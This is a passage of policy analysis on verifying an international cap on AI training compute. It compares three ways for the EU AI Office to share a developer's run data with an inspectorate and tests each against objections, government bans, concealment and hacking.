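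The counting rule matters just as much, because many chips work about twice as fast when they use shorter, 8-bit numbers. In an example from Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s working in 8-bit at half their top speed reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days, which implies a top speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations a second per chip. Their draft counts either the operations actually performed or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If the invented developer trained in 8-bit for the same 90 days, that rule would put its run at about 1.2 × 10^26 operations and make it illegal. Without such a rule, the developer could choose the method that gave the lower total.

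### Sorting the data

The table sorts the run's data by how far they travel.

| Group | Data from this run | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to the inspectorate | Notice of the run; a band for total operations (3 × 10^25 to 10^26); the data centre's chip inventory; a daily fingerprint of the job log | The inspectorate needs them to plan its checks, and a leak would do modest harm |
| Viewed on site | Number of chips in the run; job records; utilisation; electricity readings; the code that counts operations; evaluation reports | Inspectors must judge whether the records agree, but do not need copies to do so |
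| Proved without disclosure | That nobody has altered the job log; that the total stayed below 10^26; that the model tested is the model on sale | A yes or no is enough |
| Never released | Weights; complete training code and data; customers' conversations with the model | A limit on size can be checked without them, and nobody can recall a stolen copy |

The number of chips in the run belongs in the reading room because, with it, a thief could estimate the total compute much more precisely than the band allows, and the band would then protect very little. If the inspectorate's files showed 20,000 chips and 90 days, a thief could assume a utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent and put the total between 4.7 and 7.8 × 10^25. The inventory of the whole data centre does not reveal the total, because other customers may be using the remaining 30,000 chips.

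Until somebody builds a system to prove the total, inspectors would have to confirm it by reading the job records on site.

Safety tests would not change the last row, since testers can run the model on the developer's own servers.

### Three arrangements

Under **full forwarding**, the AI Office sends the inspectorate its whole file on the run, and the inspectorate makes no checks of its own. The file contains the technical documentation, the risk report, the developer's answers to questions, any test results, and the weights if the office has taken a copy. EU law already lets the office collect nearly all of this for its own work, but the office cannot ask for more just to pass it on. Sending the file would need a new rule, because Article 78(5), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, allows exchanges only with foreign regulators.

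Under the **conclusion-only** arrangement, the AI Office keeps the file and sends the inspectorate one sentence, for example that the run stayed below 10^26 operations. This is the easiest arrangement to reconcile with Article 78, since the sentence need not contain a trade secret. It still needs a new rule, because the AI Act does not limit the size of training runs and the office therefore has no reason to investigate whether a run exceeded a limit. A finding that a developer had broken the limit might also be confidential until the developer had been able to contest it.

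Under **minimal data with checks**, the inspectorate receives only the data in the table's top row and may inspect runs and data centres it chooses at random. The timetable below counts from the first day of training and assumes the developer decided the size of the run 30 days earlier. The deadlines are illustrative, except for the AI Act's two weeks for notifying the Commission.

| Day | Step | EU law in December 2026 |
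|---|---|---|
| −16 | The developer notifies the AI Office | Already required |
| −16 | The developer sends the inspectorate a copy of the notice | Allowed if the developer agrees; a duty needs a new rule |
| −16 | The AI Office tells the developer what it will pass on | Case law requires a warning before secrets are disclosed; the deadlines need a new rule |
| −9 | Last day for the developer to object; the AI Office decides | New rule |
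| −2 | The AI Office sends the inventory and the band | New rule |
| 0 to 90 | The developer sends a daily fingerprint of its job log | Allowed if the developer agrees; a duty needs a new rule |
| 14 | If the AI Office has sent nothing, the inspectorate asks the developer directly | New rule |
| 20 to 55 | Inspectors visit on a day chosen at random, with 24 hours' notice | Allowed if the developer and the cloud company agree; a right of entry needs a new rule |
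| 97 | The developer gives the AI Office the exact total | The office can already ask for it |
| 98 | The inspectorate picks log segments at random | New rule |
| 100 to 104 | Inspectors read the segments at the data centre | Allowed if the developer agrees; a right to read them needs a new rule |
| 111 | Last day for the developer to ask for secrets to be removed from the inspectors' notes | New rule |
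| 120 | The inspectorate reports its finding | New rule |
| 820 | The developer may delete its records | New rule |

The steps before training use the two-week timetable in Article 9(6) of the European Commission's 2026 implementing regulation, so there is barely enough time for the data to reach the inspectorate before the run starts. Under Article 12, each period begins on the next working day, so a notice sent on a Friday would delay the transfer by a few days.

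The visit has to happen well before the run ends. If the developer secretly moved all 50,000 chips to this run at the same utilisation, it would pass 10^26 operations after 58 days. An inspector who came on day 55 could still stop the run before then.

Even if the developer agrees to let foreign inspectors in, its home government may have to agree too, since it can order the company to keep them out.

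### Four failures

The next table puts each arrangement through the same four failures.

| Failure | Full forwarding | Conclusion only | Minimal data with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer objects | Long delay likely, because the file contains secrets that a court would protect | Little to object to, except an adverse finding | About two weeks for the basic data; a refused visit leaves the run unverified |
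| The home government forbids release | The file stops growing, and the AI Office may lose access too | Works only if the AI Office can still see the data | The inventory and electricity figures can still arrive, but not proof of the total |
| The regulator hides a run | Probably undetected | Undetected | About a 90 per cent chance of detection over two years if the data centre is on the register; much lower if it is not |
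| The inspectorate is hacked | Very serious, and permanent if the file includes weights | Minor | Moderate: chip locations, run dates and inspection plans |

**The developer objects.** A developer that fought full forwarding would have a strong case, at least for its training method. If a court suspended the transfer for 28 months, the length of the suspension over Pilkington's cartel documents, the developer could train nine models of this size in succession before the inspectorate read about the first. The AI Office could send the undisputed pages in the meantime, but a developer that wanted to delay would dispute most of them.

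With minimal data, the developer would struggle to convince a judge that disclosing a band as wide as 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 would cause it irreparable harm. It could much more easily refuse to admit inspectors, and the inspectorate could then report only that it had not verified the run. Objections hardly affect the conclusion-only arrangement, but only because the inspectorate does not ask for evidence.

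**The home government forbids release.** Such an order binds the developer, and the AI Office would keep the documents it already had. Under full forwarding, however, anything the company gave the AI Office would also reach an international body. The home government would then have a reason to stop the company from answering the AI Office at all, and the EU might lose information it needs to enforce its own law. This is a good argument against full forwarding even for people who do not worry about leaks.

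The conclusion-only arrangement works as long as the home government trusts the AI Office. Without that trust, the office has no evidence on which to base a conclusion.

Even with minimal data, inspectors could get some evidence about the invented run because its chips are in Europe and belong to a European company, which the order does not bind. That company could show them its inventory and the electricity used by the developer's chips. *How to Catch a GPU* equates 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100s, so 20,000 such chips would use around 43 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. A meter reading near that figure would support the declared number of chip-hours, but it would not show that utilisation was below 64 per cent unless inspectors could tell from the pattern of power use how hard the chips were working. The inspectorate would have to report that the run could have been legal but that it could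 not confirm this. If the chips had been in the developer's home country, the inspectorate would have even less evidence.

Suppose the AI Office leaves the run out of its reports to protect a company that European governments want to succeed. Under the conclusion-only arrangement, the inspectorate would receive a list of compliant runs that omitted this one, and everything on the list could still be true. Full forwarding would be only slightly better. Someone might notice 43.2 million unexplained chip-hours in the office's file on the data centre, but the official who removed the run could also remove the page that recorded them.

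Under minimal data with checks, the protection that takes the least effort is the notice the developer sends directly to the inspectorate. With that notice in place, the office could not hide the run without the developer's help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that reporting duties could also help show who is to blame for a violation, since a cloud company or a host government should notice the violation before an international verifier does. If the cloud company also had to report large customers to the inspectorate, the office, the developer and the cloud company would all have to keep quiet to hide the run.

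Suppose all three do. If the register lists 40 large European data centres and the inspectorate checks ten at random every quarter, the chance of picking this one is 25 per cent each quarter, about 68 per cent over a year (1 − 0.75^4) and about 90 per cent over two years. A later inspection can still find the run only because the timetable makes the developer keep its records for two years afterwards. The hidden run would account for 40 per cent of the data centre's chip-hours during those 90 days. If each segment of the log covers the same number of chip-hours, ten random segments from that period would include part of the run more than 99 per cent of the time. The inspectors would still have to recognise a false entry.

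Random checks will not find the run if the data centre is not on the register. A site with 20,000 chips would need about 20 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find sites above about ten. But the developer could stay below that by using 9,000 chips for 200 days or by spreading the work over several small buildings. Chip records might not reveal the run either. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and this run needs less than half a per cent of the remainder. The inspectorate would then depend on satellites, sales records and whistleblowers. Both Baker and colleagues and Scher and colleagues give whistleblowers an important role, and the draft treaty offers them asylum.

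**The inspectorate is hacked.** Under full forwarding, thieves would get the developer's training method, its account of how it protects its models, and perhaps the weights. The developer could change its defences but could not make the rest secret again. The conclusion-only arrangement does best here, since the thieves would get only a list of findings that might soon be public anyway.

Under minimal data, they would learn where the chips are, when large runs start and roughly how big they are. A competitor could use this to guess when the next model would appear. They might also find the inspectorate's plans for its random checks, and the loss of those plans could damage the agreement more than the loss of any firm data. A government that knew which ten data centres the inspectors would visit next quarter could move a forbidden run to one of the other thirty. The inspectorate should therefore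 choose each site at random shortly before the visit, so that there is no list to steal. The day before they travel, inspectors could roll dice in front of witnesses from several member states.
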